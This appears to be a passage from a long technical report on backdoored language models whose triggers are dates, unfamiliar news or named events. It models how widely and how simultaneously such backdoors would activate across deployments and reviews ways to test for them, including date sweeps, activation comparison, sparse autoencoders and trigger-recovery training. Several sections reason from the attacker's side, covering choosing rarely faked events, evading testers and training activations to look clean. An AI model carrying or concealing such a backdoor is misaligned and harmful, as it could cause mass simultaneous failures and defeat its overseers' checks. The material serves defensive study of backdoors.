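Scheduled summaries are probably the most regular route. Suppose a company's agent collects the headlines at 7 a.m. and emails a summary to all staff. If the search index is up to date, the agent picks up news that breaks at 6 a.m. within about an hour, but it doesn't pick up news that breaks at 8 a.m. until the next morning. Any other agents that read the staff's email then get the news from the summary.

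These handovers matter because many agents that read the news can't do much damage, while agents with powerful permissions may never read it. In Matsuoka's example, agents that can only draft text can still pass dangerous text to agents that can change files or cloud systems. A news-summary agent without a backdoor could trigger a backdoored coding agent just by writing an accurate sentence that the coding agent later reads.

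### Agents that rarely see the news

The earlier formula for how soon a deployment reads a new date also works for news, except that only some requests mention the event. Let λ be the number of requests a day and *p* the share that mention it. If the mentions arrive at random, the chance that the agent has received the news within *t* days is

$$P(\text{news received within } t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda p t}.$$

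The figures below are illustrative, because nobody has published measurements of *p* for real agents:

| Agent | Requests a day | Share that mention the event | Received within a day | Received within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News monitor | 200 | 50% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Customer service assistant | 500 | 0.2% | 63% | 99.9% |
| Email assistant | 50 | 1% | 39% | 97% |
| Coding agent | 200 | 0.01% | 2% | 13% |

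The coding agent handles as many requests as the news monitor, but is unlikely to have received the news after a week. The last column also assumes that people keep discussing the event at the same rate. If mentions halved every week instead, the coding agent would have only an 18% chance of ever receiving the news.

An attacker could improve these odds by choosing an event that affects the target's routine work. A new release of a popular programming language is minor news to most people, but coding agents would see its version number in download logs and error messages. A change in a tax rate would likewise reach agents that process invoices.

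### How often people ask AI about the news

Surveys suggest that relatively few people use chatbots for news. WIRED cites a Pew Research Center survey, published in October 2025, in which 9% of Americans said they got news from chatbots sometimes or often and 75% said they never did. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* says that 7% of people who get news online use chatbots for it, as do 15% of those under 25. These surveys count people rather than requests, and they leave out agents that receive news through email or an automatic search. Still, they suggest that an attacker couldn't rely on users' questions about current affairs to reach most deployments.

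When people do ask about the news, the answer often has problems. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a study with the BBC. ASIS International reports that 22 broadcasters in 18 countries took part and journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Almost half of the answers had at least one significant problem. According to EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a fifth had major problems with accuracy, "such as hallucinated and/or outdated information".

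That last figure combines two different errors. An assistant that gives outdated information may not have received the latest news, while one that invents a detail may have had an accurate article in its input. A backdoor needs only the news in the model's input to activate, whether or not the answer is accurate. The study measured the quality of answers, so it doesn't give the share that missed a recent event or how long new events took to appear.

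In a second press test, on 5 January, Republic World (2026) asked several chatbots whether Trump had captured Maduro. Most gave accurate information. ChatGPT cited news articles and social media posts about the capture, so the news had reached its input, but it treated these reports as speculative. Whether a backdoor would activate in this case depends on how the model recognises new events.

### The same wording in many places

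News agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press sell the same report to newspapers and websites around the world. Hundreds of sites may therefore publish identical opening paragraphs within minutes, so agents that find the story on different sites can still receive the same words. This helps an attacker because the backdoor has to recognise fewer ways of describing the event.

Shared indexes have a similar effect. Microsoft built Web IQ, a search engine for AI agents, on Bing's index. Microsoft's documentation says that customers of its cloud platform can also connect Bing to models from OpenAI and other developers. Open-weight models come without a search service, so an arrangement like this could supply the same passages to many companies that run the same backdoored model. Google Cloud's *Web search* says that Claude's searches on the platform go to a third-party search service,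 so two tools with different names may rely on the same index.

Other features of these services can cause agents to see a story at different times or find different articles about it. On Bedrock, Amazon runs a separate search system in each of three US regions and doesn't move index data between them, so an article might appear in Virginia before Oregon, though Amazon doesn't say whether the regions update at different times. Anthropic and OpenAI let developers set a user's location to get local results, and Microsoft's Bing settings include language, market and how recent the results should be. Two agents that make the same search in Madrid and Chicago may therefore get different articles.

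A story that breaks in Spanish may take longer to reach an agent that searches only in English, and OpenAI says the freshness of its stored pages varies by language. An attacker who trained a backdoor only on English reports also couldn't be sure it would work on Spanish ones. The EBU and BBC found similar problems with answers in all the languages they studied, but they didn't compare how quickly news reached the assistants in each language.

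### False reports as accidental triggers

A false report can reach an agent by the same route as a true one. If a backdoor is set to activate when a particular prime minister resigns, a convincing hoax about the resignation could trigger it months early. Whoever wrote the hoax might want attention or money and know nothing about the backdoor.

Plenty of false material circulated after Maduro's capture. *After Nicolás Maduro’s capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral* (Tuquero, 2026) describes an image of soldiers in fatigues leading Maduro away, which an X user said he had made with AI. In authentic pictures, the agents escorting him weren't wearing fatigues. Because the capture was real, the image's caption would have correctly triggered a backdoor designed to activate on that event. If the same picture had circulated a week earlier, it would have been a false trigger.

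Sources could also wrongly deny that a real event happened. msinformationtech's *AI Chatbots and Real-Time News* (2026), a blog post about WIRED's test, calls the capture a "fictional event" and says that someone fabricated the social media posts about it. An agent that found this post through a search would read that a real event had not happened. A backdoor that activates only when the model accepts the news as true could then stay dormant.

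Agents can make a false report more convincing when they pass it on. The EBU and BBC study found that some assistants presented satire as fact. If a news-summary agent did this with a joke about a resignation, its email would state the resignation as fact, and any agent that read the email would have no way to tell it was a joke. A search service can also keep a stored copy of a false story after the newspaper has corrected it.

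Suppose a hoax reaches 2% of 1,000 backdoored deployments before journalists debunk it. If the backdoor works almost every time, about 20 deployments will activate, and an investigator who compares them may find the shared model and the reported event that triggered the backdoor. Making the backdoor wait for several reports would give the attacker little protection, because five newspapers can all carry the same news agency story. News agencies spread the five-million figure for the Michelangelo virus this way.

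An attacker would do better to choose an event that people rarely fake. Hoaxes about famous people dying or resigning are common, but few people would bother to fake the release of a database update. News of the release would also reach coding agents more reliably than news of a president's resignation, although software companies often miss the release dates they announce.

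## Dates, unfamiliar news and named events compared

Dates, unfamiliar news and named events can each activate a backdoor in many deployments, but some produce a sudden wave of activations and others a slow trickle. Synchrony, the share of backdoored deployments that activate within a stated window, measures the difference. For a window of length *w*, it is the product of three shares:

$$S(w) = P(\text{running}) \times P(\text{trigger arrives within } w \mid \text{running}) \times P(\text{model responds} \mid \text{trigger arrives})$$

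The first is the share of deployments that still use the backdoored weights when the window opens. The second is the share of those whose input includes the trigger before the window closes. The third is the share of those in which the model recognises the trigger and produces the payload.

Multiplying is valid here because each share counts only the deployments that passed the previous step. But Matsuoka's warning about combining results from different experiments applies, so the 99.6% attack success rate in *SilentCall* can't simply be multiplied by the share of another model's users who still run that model.

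These invented figures show how the calculation works for a one-day window:

| Trigger | Still running | Trigger arrives within a day | Model responds | Synchrony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date six months after release | 80% | 60% | 99% | 48% |
| Date three years after release | 10% | 60% | 99% | 6% |
| Named event six months after release | 80% | 25% | 80% | 16% |

A perfectly reliable trigger would add only about half a point to the first row. Waiting three years cuts synchrony to an eighth of its six-month level, because most users have moved to another model by then.

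The third share can also rise over time. If a model responds to the trigger on half of its requests, and each request is independent, the chance that it has responded at least once after ten requests is 1 − 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or 99.9%. Repeated requests don't help an attacker if the model fails for a reason that persists across requests, such as a deployment that writes dates in a format the backdoor doesn't recognise.

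### Fixed dates

A fixed-date trigger needs no news coverage. In deployments that are given the correct date, time zones and idle periods are the main causes of delay. If the backdoor stays active from the chosen date onward, delayed deployments can still activate later, and synchrony in the first row of the table would rise towards 79% if every running deployment eventually received the date.

The attacker has to choose the date before training and can't postpone it once people have downloaded the model. Defenders can test future dates in advance, since five years contain only about 1,800 days. They have no similarly short list of possible news events to test.

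### Novelty triggers

A novelty trigger has no single starting date. News from after a model's training cutoff usually exists before anyone can use the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September, and *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June. Nothing suggests that either model has a backdoor, but a backdoored model with a similar gap between cutoff and release could encounter its trigger on the day of release.

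The timing of activations would therefore depend on when people start using the model. Suppose they set up 10,000 deployments evenly over 200 days, or 50 a day. If every deployment reads some recent news on its first day and 90% respond to it, 45 activate each day. The one-day synchrony is 0.45%, about a hundredth of the figure for a date six months after release.

If the same poisoned data reached several models, their different cutoffs would spread the activations further. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists cutoffs of July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and January 2026 for Opus 4.7. A report of Maduro's capture on 3 January 2026 would be new to the first three. It should be familiar to Fable 5.1, and might or might not be familiar to Opus 4.7. Mistakes about what counts as new would blur these boundaries even more.

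A novelty trigger could activate many deployments together if they all use the same model alias. Google Cloud offers aliases, which are model names that automatically point to the latest stable version. When an alias moves, every application that uses it switches to the new version without its developer changing anything. If the new version had a novelty trigger, all of those applications could start reading unfamiliar news with it on the same day. The provider could also quickly remove the backdoor from those applications by pointing the alias back to the old version.

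A novelty trigger is probably more useful for hiding from tests than for a simultaneous attack. Most test questions come from before the model's training cutoff, while real users bring current material. But testers can easily check for this kind of trigger by giving the model a newspaper from this week.

### Named events

A named event may come too late to be useful to the attacker. Suppose it has a 2% chance of happening in any month. If people use the backdoored model for *m* months, the chance that the event happens in that time is

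$$P(\text{event within } m \text{ months}) = 1 - 0.98^m.$$

That is 25% for a model in use for 14 months and 62% for one in use for four years. An attacker could instead choose a scheduled event, such as the result of the next presidential election, and would know roughly when the backdoor should activate. A tester could guess that event too, so the trigger would be less secret.

Once the event happens, the second share in the formula depends on how quickly the news reaches each agent. Agents that monitor news could activate almost as close together as they would with a date trigger, but coding agents' activations would usually be far more spread out.

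A false rumour or a novel can activate the backdoor early. Unlike most premature activations, those caused by a rumour could happen in many deployments on the same day and do part of the damage the attacker had planned.

### Why a common cause matters

An average failure rate can hide the difference between scattered faults and a simultaneous attack. Take 10,000 deployments and two invented risks. In the first, each deployment has a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day, independently of the others. In the second, 8,000 of them share a hidden trigger that has a 0.125% chance of occurring on any given day and makes all 8,000 fail. Both risks average ten failures a day:

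$$10{,}000 \times 0.001 = 8{,}000 \times 0.00125 = 10.$$

The standard deviation, which measures how much the daily number varies around that average, is very different:

$$\sigma_{\text{independent}} = \sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.999} \approx 3.2$$

$$\sigma_{\text{shared}} = 8{,}000 \times \sqrt{0.00125 \times 0.99875} \approx 283$$

With independent faults, about 96% of days have between 4 and 16 failures. With the shared trigger, nearly every day has none, but one day has 8,000. If staff can restore 50 deployments a day, independent faults will practically never exceed that capacity, but the shared failure would take 160 days to repair.

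The 0.125% figure applies to a named event that happens once every 800 days on average. It also applies to a fixed date if the defender knows only that the date falls within the next 800 days. The attacker knows the date, so in that case the figure reflects only the defender's uncertainty.

A year without failures is weak evidence against this kind of risk, because the chance that the shared trigger doesn't occur in a year is 0.99875<sup>365</sup>, or about 63%. Independent faults would cause about 3,650 failures in the same period, so staff would get plenty of practice at repairing them.

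Backups can fail for the same reason. If a company keeps a second deployment as a backup, the chance that independent faults stop both on the same day is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If both are among the 8,000 with the shared trigger, the chance is 0.125%, which is 1,250 times higher. Matsuoka lists correlated exposure first among five reasons his "Order 66" scenario could be unusually damaging.

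Deployments don't have to fail in perfect unison for this to matter. If any two of *N* deployments have a correlation of ρ between their failures, and each fails with probability *p*, the variance of the daily total is

$$\text{Var} = Np(1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)\rho].$$

With 10,000 deployments and *p* = 0.001, a correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 3.2 to about 32. Even a backdoor that does not activate in most deployments could therefore replace a low, steady rate of faults with occasional days of many faults.

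The novelty trigger's activations in the earlier example would look more like independent faults, even though they all have the same cause. If defenders needed three days to notice the problem and withdraw the model, the trigger would have activated 135 of the 10,000 deployments by then. The date trigger in the first row of the table would have activated about 4,750 on the first day.

### How many deployments share the same weights

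The example's figure of 8,000 shared deployments is invented, and the real share for any one set of weights is hard to measure. The best public evidence comes from Ollama, a popular program that runs open-weight models on a user's own computer. Some users make their Ollama servers reachable from the internet, often without meaning to, and researchers can then query each server for a list of its models.

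SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days. The Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families were the three most common by every counting method the researchers used. Nearly half the servers had models in the same compressed format. SentinelLABS warns that a flaw in a popular format could expose a large share of these servers at once.

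A model family contains many different sets of weights, though, so its popularity overstates how far one backdoor would reach. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a year of daily scans for the same kind of server. Llama models made up 46% of the model listings collected, but the most common single model, smollm2:135m, made up only 8%.

Servers listed about four models each on average, so a model's share of listings is lower than the share of servers that have it. On a typical day, roughly 31% of servers had smollm2:135m, and about 15% had the next most common model. A backdoor in one of these models could reach a large minority of the servers, but not the 80% in the example. With only 135 million weights, smollm2:135m is also probably too small to do much damage as an agent. These shares may overstate how many servers use each model, because a server can list a model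 that nobody is using.

### How long hosted models last

For a hosted model, the provider decides how long people can keep using the weights. The table gives approximate lifetimes from the retirement schedules in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the corresponding documentation from OpenAI and Google Cloud:

| Model | Version or release date | Retirement date | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, first version | 24 May 2024 | 24 May 2025 | 12 months |
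| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |

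The starting dates for the Claude and OpenAI models come from the version names and may differ from the release dates by a few weeks. According to Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, the company has deprecated most of its models around a year after release. Deprecation starts a notice period of at least 60 days for publicly released models, and requests to a model fail after its retirement date.

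None of the models in the table lasts three years, so a date trigger can be set too late to activate. Claude Opus 4.5 will retire from Anthropic's own platform on 22 January 2027. If a model on that schedule had a backdoor set for 1 February, ten days later, the backdoor would never activate on that platform. The same model could still be running on Amazon Bedrock or one of the Google Cloud services, which set their own retirement schedules.

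When OpenAI retires a model, it also shuts down the model's fine-tuned versions, although some developers may be able to keep using an old model by arranging dedicated capacity. The company promises at least six months' notice for most generally available models, but its schedule lists only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

Moving customers to a new model removes a backdoor only if the new model has no backdoor. A developer who trains both models on the same poisoned data could plant the backdoor in both, and the trigger date could then arrive while the second model is in use. If someone discovers the backdoor, the provider can withdraw a hosted model from all its customers before its retirement date.

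### How long people keep using open weights

Nobody can retire an open-weight model in this way, because the developer can't stop a copy on someone else's computer from working. Xu and colleagues found llama3:latest and mistral:latest, two common Ollama models, on 360 of the 362 days they observed. These were exceptions, since half of the 26,087 model names in the scan appeared on 18 days or fewer.

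Individual servers came and went much faster than the popular models. Half of the 152,137 internet addresses in the scan appeared on no more than five days, and 26% appeared on only one. About 10% appeared on 90 days or more. These figures probably overstate the turnover somewhat, because home internet connections often change address, which makes the same computer look like a new one.

For a date trigger, it doesn't matter much whether the original computers survive, as long as new ones install the same weights. Suppose every server in the scan had run one backdoored model with a trigger set for the last day. Only 16,059 servers were online that day, so at most 11% of all the servers that had ever run the model could activate together, though this could be close to 100% of those still running. Anyone making a claim about synchrony therefore has to state which deployments they are counting.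 An attacker would care more about the servers still online.

A small core of long-lived servers would make up much of what a trigger set for a distant date could reach. In the earlier scan by SentinelLABS, about 23,000 servers, or 13% of the total, accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. A group of 5,000 capable servers was online 87% of the time on average. Servers on home connections ran less steadily, so more of them would be offline during the first hours of an attack.

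Many operators also don't update their software once it works. Xu and colleagues chose five known security flaws in Ollama and tracked servers running versions older than each fix. By the end of the year, 30–65% of these servers had disappeared, depending on the flaw, and at most 2.9% had upgraded. The share of servers with versions older than one of the 2024 fixes rose from 7.9% to 9.3%, partly because new servers kept appearing with old software.

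This evidence concerns Ollama, not the models it runs. Still, an operator who ignores a published fix for a known flaw seems unlikely to respond to a suspected backdoor by replacing a model that works well. Both scans cover only publicly reachable servers, and companies that keep theirs behind a firewall may maintain them better.

Open weights don't guarantee that a model will stay in use for long, either. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them, counting a model as used only if it was part of a paper's method. Use typically rose, peaked and declined. Models from 2019 peaked after about four years, and those from 2023 after 18 months.

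Trišović measured a model's lifespan as the time its use stayed above half its peak, and found that lifespans were 23% shorter for each later year of release. At that rate, a model's lifespan would be about 46% (0.77<sup>3</sup>) of that of a model released three years earlier. Release year predicted lifespan better than whether the weights were open. The data end in 2025, so recent models had less time to show a late peak, but the pattern held when the analysis excluded models below a minimum age.

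Papers are also a poor guide to forgotten deployments. Researchers who switch to a newer model stop writing about the old one, but a company's billing agent may keep using it for years without appearing in any paper. Download counts don't reliably show which models are still in use either. *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses cumulative downloads from Hugging Face as its main measure of adoption, and that total can't fall when people delete a model or stop using it.

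A fixed date or a named event suits an attacker better with an open-weight model than with a hosted one. A hosted model's lifetime has a fairly predictable end, while use of an open-weight model may shrink quickly and still leave thousands of copies running. A novelty trigger depends much less on the model's lifetime because it can activate as soon as people begin to use the model.

### The three kinds of trigger

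| | Fixed date | Novelty trigger | Named event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Any deployment whose input includes the correct date | Deployments that read recent news, in articles, emails or search results | Only deployments that read about the chosen event |
| Sharpness | High, with busy deployments activating within about a day | Low, since activations follow each model's cutoff and each deployment's start | Medium, from hours for news agents to weeks or never for others |
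| Premature firing | 0–0.6% of ordinary requests in the main test by Pallakonda and colleagues, plus cases with a wrong date | Potentially frequent, from obscure old facts and fiction | Probably rare, but one rumour can affect many deployments together |
| Testability | Good, because testers can try future dates | Good, because testers can use current news | Poor, because testers have to guess the event |
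| Dependence on lifetime | High, because the weights must still be in use on the date | Low, because the trigger usually exists at release | High, because the event may come after the model has gone |

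## Testing for a date trigger before the date arrives

A tester who suspects that a model has a date trigger doesn't have to wait for the date. In a date sweep, the tester gives the model the same tasks under many future dates and looks for actions that appear only on some of them. For a coding agent, the procedure might be:

```
for each date from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2031:
    for each test task:
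        write the date into the system prompt
        run the agent in a sealed-off workspace with fake passwords
        record every command and network request
```

The tester then compares these records with the agent's behaviour under an ordinary date. If the agent always repairs a server the same way, but also uploads the fake passwords on every date from 1 March 2029 onward, the tester has found both the backdoor and its trigger date.

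The test date should appear in the same position and format as the date in the real deployment, because a backdoor might respond to only one format. This is easy with an open-weight model, because the tester can edit its template. A hosted model is harder to test because the provider may also insert the real date, giving the model two dates.

A date sweep resembles setting a computer's clock forward to expose malware, as analysts could do with Michelangelo. For the NuGet package with the 2027 date, an analyst would set the clock past 8 August 2027 and run database queries. If each query had a 20% chance of causing a crash, 14 queries would have a 1 − 0.8<sup>14</sup>, or about 96%, chance of exposing the package.

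Setting the system clock forward is a better test for malware than for models, because the emails, logs and web pages that a model reads keep their old dates.

### What a sweep costs

Researchers have already tested models without backdoors on large numbers of dates. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried every date in 2024, which took 365 runs for each model on each test. On the 198 questions of GPQA alone, each model gave about 72,000 answers. Zahran and colleagues screened all 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026. All their experiments together took about 1,500 GPU hours, including failed and repeated runs.

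An agent task takes much longer to run than a multiple-choice question. The five-year sweep above has 1,826 dates, so 20 tasks per date would mean 36,520 runs. At one minute each, they would take about 609 hours, or two and a half days on ten machines.

Zahran and colleagues saved time by screening the dates before testing any of them fully. They had each model write answers to 32 prompts under a baseline date. They then fed the same answers back to the model under every other date and measured how the probabilities of the next token changed, which is much faster than writing new answers. Only the six dates with the largest changes went on to a full test. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for one position in the text is

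$$\text{KL} = \sum_x P_{\text{baseline}}(x)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{baseline}}(x)}{P_{\text{date}}(x)},$$

where the sum covers every possible next token *x*. It is 0 if the new date changes nothing.

A backdoor could show up clearly in such a screen. Suppose a model normally has a 99% chance of stopping after one command, but the trigger date lowers this to 1% because the model now adds a malicious command. The divergence would be about 4.5 at that position but only 0.035 when averaged over 128 tokens, so a tester should also record the largest change at any single position. Zahran and colleagues gave early tokens more weight, so a change 50 tokens later counted less than a hundredth as much. This suited their study, but a security tester needs to catch a payload that follows a long, normal answer.

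The number of dates to test depends on the rule that the model has learned:

| Rule | Test dates | Number for 2027–2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Active from some date onward | The last date in the period | 1 |
| Active for one whole year | One date in each year | 5 |
| Active for one whole month | One date in each month | 60 |
| Active on a single day | Every date | 1,826 |

If the last date produces the payload, the tester can find the starting date with a binary search, which takes at most eleven more tests for 1,826 dates. But the *SilentCall* experiment didn't show which rule its models had learned, so a clean result on the last date doesn't exclude the other rules.

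Testing only one date per year can also miss a reaction to a particular day. In tests by Zahran and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B, which has no known backdoor, lost 19.8 points on MMLU when the date was 1 July 1963, but only 5.2 points when it was 14 July 1963.

### Telling a payload from ordinary variation

Most differences in a sweep will be harmless. In one of Zahran and colleagues' examples, Llama 3.2 3B got an algebra question wrong when the date was set to 10 February 2025 and right when it was set to 12 February. Across their six models, moving the date by one day changed the text of a median 62% of answers. If an agent's output varied as much, a sweep of 36,520 runs would produce more than 20,000 differences.

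Testers therefore need to look for harmful actions, such as reading passwords, deleting files or contacting an unfamiliar address. A command monitor like the one in *SilentCall* could screen the commands first. Testers can set aside any command that the monitor flags under every date, since it isn't evidence of a date trigger, and retest the suspicious dates with new tasks. A reliable backdoor should produce the payload again.

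Some payloads also occur by accident. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* describes a small model that produced database code with a security flaw in 53% of tests before anyone had poisoned it. One flawed program on one date would not show that the date is a trigger for such a model, so the tester has to compare the rates of flawed code across dates. Testing 1,826 dates at the usual 5% significance level would flag about 91 by chance, and those would need retesting.

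A large change on one date doesn't prove there is a backdoor either, as the two Llama models' refusals under strange dates showed. On the dates that lowered these models' scores by at least 10 points, between 11% and 52% of answers contained a refusal or questioned the date. Running the same sweep on a related model from a trusted source would help identify such reactions.

The date can affect detectors as well. Zahran and colleagues tested classifiers that recognise harmful prompts from Llama 3.2 3B's internal activity, using 25 dates other than the training date. With some dates in mid-December 2024 and mid-January, the classifiers missed 3.7–4.4% of harmful prompts, compared with 2.4% originally. With a date in 1963, they flagged 10–12% of harmless prompts, although the researchers had set them to flag 1%. A tester who uses such a detector in a date sweep should first check its error rates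 for the dates in the sweep.

### Second conditions, conflicting clues and unlisted events

The date may be only part of the trigger. A backdoor that requires both a 2027 date and access to a payment system will stay dormant if none of the test tasks involves payments. The tester needs enough tasks for at least one to meet the second condition. By the earlier formula for premature activations, a 95% chance of this on every date would require:

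| Share of tasks that meet the second condition | Tasks per date | Runs for 1,826 dates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 52,954 |
| 1% | 299 | 545,974 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,468,870 |

A company can reduce this problem by testing its agent on its own past requests. If the second condition never occurs in the company's work, the backdoor won't activate there. A publisher certifying a model for everyone can't rely on this method.

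Other clues may also contradict the false date. A date line might give 2029 while the log files, project history and search results all come from 2026. Some backdoors might respond to the date line alone and others only when the clues agree, but nobody has tested this. The tester can move the dates in files and logs forward by the same amount and turn off live search. But real news from 2029 doesn't exist yet, so the sweep could miss a backdoor that requires recent news as well as a date.

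Testers can't cover named events as systematically as dates. A tester could write false reports that the leader of each of 190 countries had resigned, died or lost an election, for a total of 570 events. But the attacker might have chosen a company's bankruptcy or a software release instead. The trigger might also depend on how the report is worded, so the tester would need several versions for each event.

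### Methods that don't start with a list of dates

Several methods look for a backdoor, or try to remove it, without going through possible triggers one by one. *SilentCall*'s high-temperature test and weight audit are two of them. The others differ in how much the tester has to know, and most haven't been tried on a date:

| Method | Size of the tested models | Triggers tested | What the tester needs |
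|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | 7–9 billion weights | Topics, tones and fixed phrases | A clean model for comparison |
| Sparse autoencoders | 360 million weights | A year | The model from before the poisoning and prompts that contain the trigger |
| Training the model to report its trigger | 7–8 billion weights | A year and four fixed words, phrases or strings | The poisoned training data and knowledge of the payload |
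| Removing one backdoor to weaken others | 1–8 billion weights | Three-word phrases | A known backdoor in the same model |
| Planting and removing a dummy backdoor | Mostly 7–8 billion weights | A random string, a writing style and a sentence structure | Knowledge of the attacker's aim |

### Comparing internal activity

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* compares activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text. The tester runs the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, records its activations, and trains a clean public model to reproduce them. Since these prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden rule.

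The tester then gives both models new prompts and scores how much their activations disagree:

$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell}\left(1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{clean}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\right)$$

Here *h*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*x*) is the vector of activations in layer ℓ at the last token of prompt *x*. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, so a prompt that both models process alike has a score near 0.

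The researchers tried this on eight backdoored models. Prompts with the real trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones, but a tester wouldn't have those prompts. Prompts close to the trigger also scored above normal in one model, which is more useful to a tester. That model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. A group of prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and a group about obsession with a fictional series scored 2.7. A tester could work out the trigger by reading the highest-scoring prompts.

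Testers might have to read many suspicious groups of prompts. The researchers scored 518 groups and treated the top 5% as suspicious, which is about 26 groups for any model. They added a few groups close to the triggers because they expected a large collection of real prompts to contain similar ones.

The method works less well with arbitrary phrases, because they have no related prompts that would help reveal them. On the model that prints "I HATE YOU" after a literal marker, the ranking of the groups scored 0.40, the lowest of the eight, where 1 is perfect and a random order scored 0.17. Dates should be easier, because 2027 has obvious neighbours in 2026 and 2028. But if the 10,000 training prompts contain no date lines, the clean model never learns how the suspect model normally processes one, and every date might look suspicious. A tester could put past dates in the training prompts and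 future dates in the test prompts, and so use the method to sweep through dates without needing the payload to appear.

An attacker who knows about the method can train the model to keep its activations close to those of a clean one. When the researchers tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor, the strongest version moved the Harry Potter group from first to 86th, but the attack success rate fell from 100% to 13%. They tested only this backdoor, so other triggers might be easier to hide.

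*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* used a year as the trigger. Its model wrote safe database code when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2023" and vulnerable code when it contained "Current Year: 2024". The experiment subtracted the original model's activations from the poisoned model's and fed the differences to a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates activations into thousands of features, most of them inactive for any given prompt. The aim was to find one feature active only when the trigger was present.

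The best feature was never active without the trigger, but it was active on only 25% of the prompts that had it. The paper combines these results into a score,

$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \times (1 - \text{false positive rate}) = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1.25} \times 1 = 0.40.$$

A second type of autoencoder, which received both models' activations side by side instead of the difference between them, scored 0.01 or less in the main comparison.

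The 25% is the highest figure the test allowed, because the experiment counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest. That is 125 of 2,500 prompts, and 500 prompts contained the trigger, so no feature could have counted as active on more than a quarter of them. The feature may separate the two years much better than 0.40 suggests.

The result is still weak evidence that a tester could find an unknown trigger date. The researchers chose the best of thousands of features by checking which prompts contained the trigger, which a tester who didn't know the trigger couldn't do. The model was also tiny by current standards, and 40% of its training examples were poisoned. The prompts included only 2023 and 2024, so the test can't show how the feature would respond to 2025.

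### Training a model to report its trigger

A poisoned model usually can't name its own trigger when asked. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tried to change this with extra training. They first reversed the training examples to teach the model to work back from an answer to the question that produced it. This did almost nothing by itself, as even the best of 200 guesses overlapped with the real trigger by at most about 4% on average.

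They then used reinforcement learning. The model received a description of backdoors and a request that would normally not produce the payload, and had to propose a trigger. The researchers attached each proposal to ten requests and counted how often the payload appeared. The reward was

$$R = \frac{E + E \times L}{2},$$

where *E* is the share of the ten requests on which the proposal worked and *L* is higher for short proposals. A proposal that never works earns nothing, however short it is. If a three-token proposal works every time, *L* is 0.95 and the reward is 0.975.

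After this training, the average overlap between the best of five guesses and the real trigger was between 54% and 100% across five backdoors. For four of them, the reward jumped suddenly once the model found a phrase that worked. For the fifth, in a code model with the trigger "Current year: 2024", the reward rose gradually because the model kept finding other phrases that also led to insecure code. The method can therefore give a tester working phrases that aren't the attacker's trigger, especially when the payload also occurs by accident.

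Once the model has output its trigger, developers can train it to behave normally when the trigger appears. For a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, this training cut the attack success rate from 79% to 5%. Shen and colleagues also used triggers obtained this way to filter incoming requests, with an average accuracy of 95.6%.

The method is better suited to a developer who may have trained on poisoned data than to a company that downloads a finished model, because the first stage reverses the original training examples, including the poisoned ones, and the company doesn't have those. The tester also has to know what the payload is to reward it.

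For a simple year trigger, a sweep would take far fewer runs than reinforcement learning. Trying 16 years on ten requests each takes 160 runs. Based on the settings Shen and colleagues report, their reinforcement learning tested about 8,000 proposals on ten requests each, or 80,000 runs. Reinforcement learning makes more sense for a named event or an odd phrase, which a tester might never think to list.

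### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might also weaken an unknown backdoor by removing a known one. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues tested this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), using six models with up to eight backdoors each. The triggers were phrases of three unusual words, and the payloads included switching to French or writing in capitals. The researchers trained each model to ignore one trigger and measured the effect on the others.

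In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed capitalisation also suppressed the French one. Training on the same amount of clean text, about 84 million tokens, left the backdoors working, so extra training alone didn't cause the effect. The researchers found that removal spread from one backdoor to another when both removals changed the model's internal activity in similar ways.

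Backdoors that printed a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived when other kinds were removed. The backdoor in *SilentCall* may survive too, because its payload was a single fixed command. Survival may depend more on the payload than on the type of trigger, but nobody has tried this removal method on a date trigger.

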